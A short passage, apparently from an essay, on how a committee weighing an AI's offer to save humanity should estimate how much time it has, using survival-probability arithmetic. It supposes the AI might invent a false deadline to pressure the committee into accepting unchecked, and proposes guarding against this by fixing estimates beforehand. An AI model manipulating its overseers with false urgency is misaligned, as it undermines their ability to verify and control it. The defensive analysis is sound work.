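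The committee also needs its own estimate of how much time it has. Suppose the 1% is humanity's chance of surviving the next century, with the same risk every year. Waiting ten years to study the AI would then carry a 37% chance of extinction, so the study would be worthwhile only if it could raise the AI's chance of saving everyone from 50% to at least 79%. If the century's survival chance is 80%, waiting ten years carries only about a 2% chance of extinction. A false deadline could push the committee into accepting before it had checked anything. To guard against this, the committee could write down its estimates of the danger and the time available before opening the message, and revise them later only for reasons it could confirm without the sender's help.
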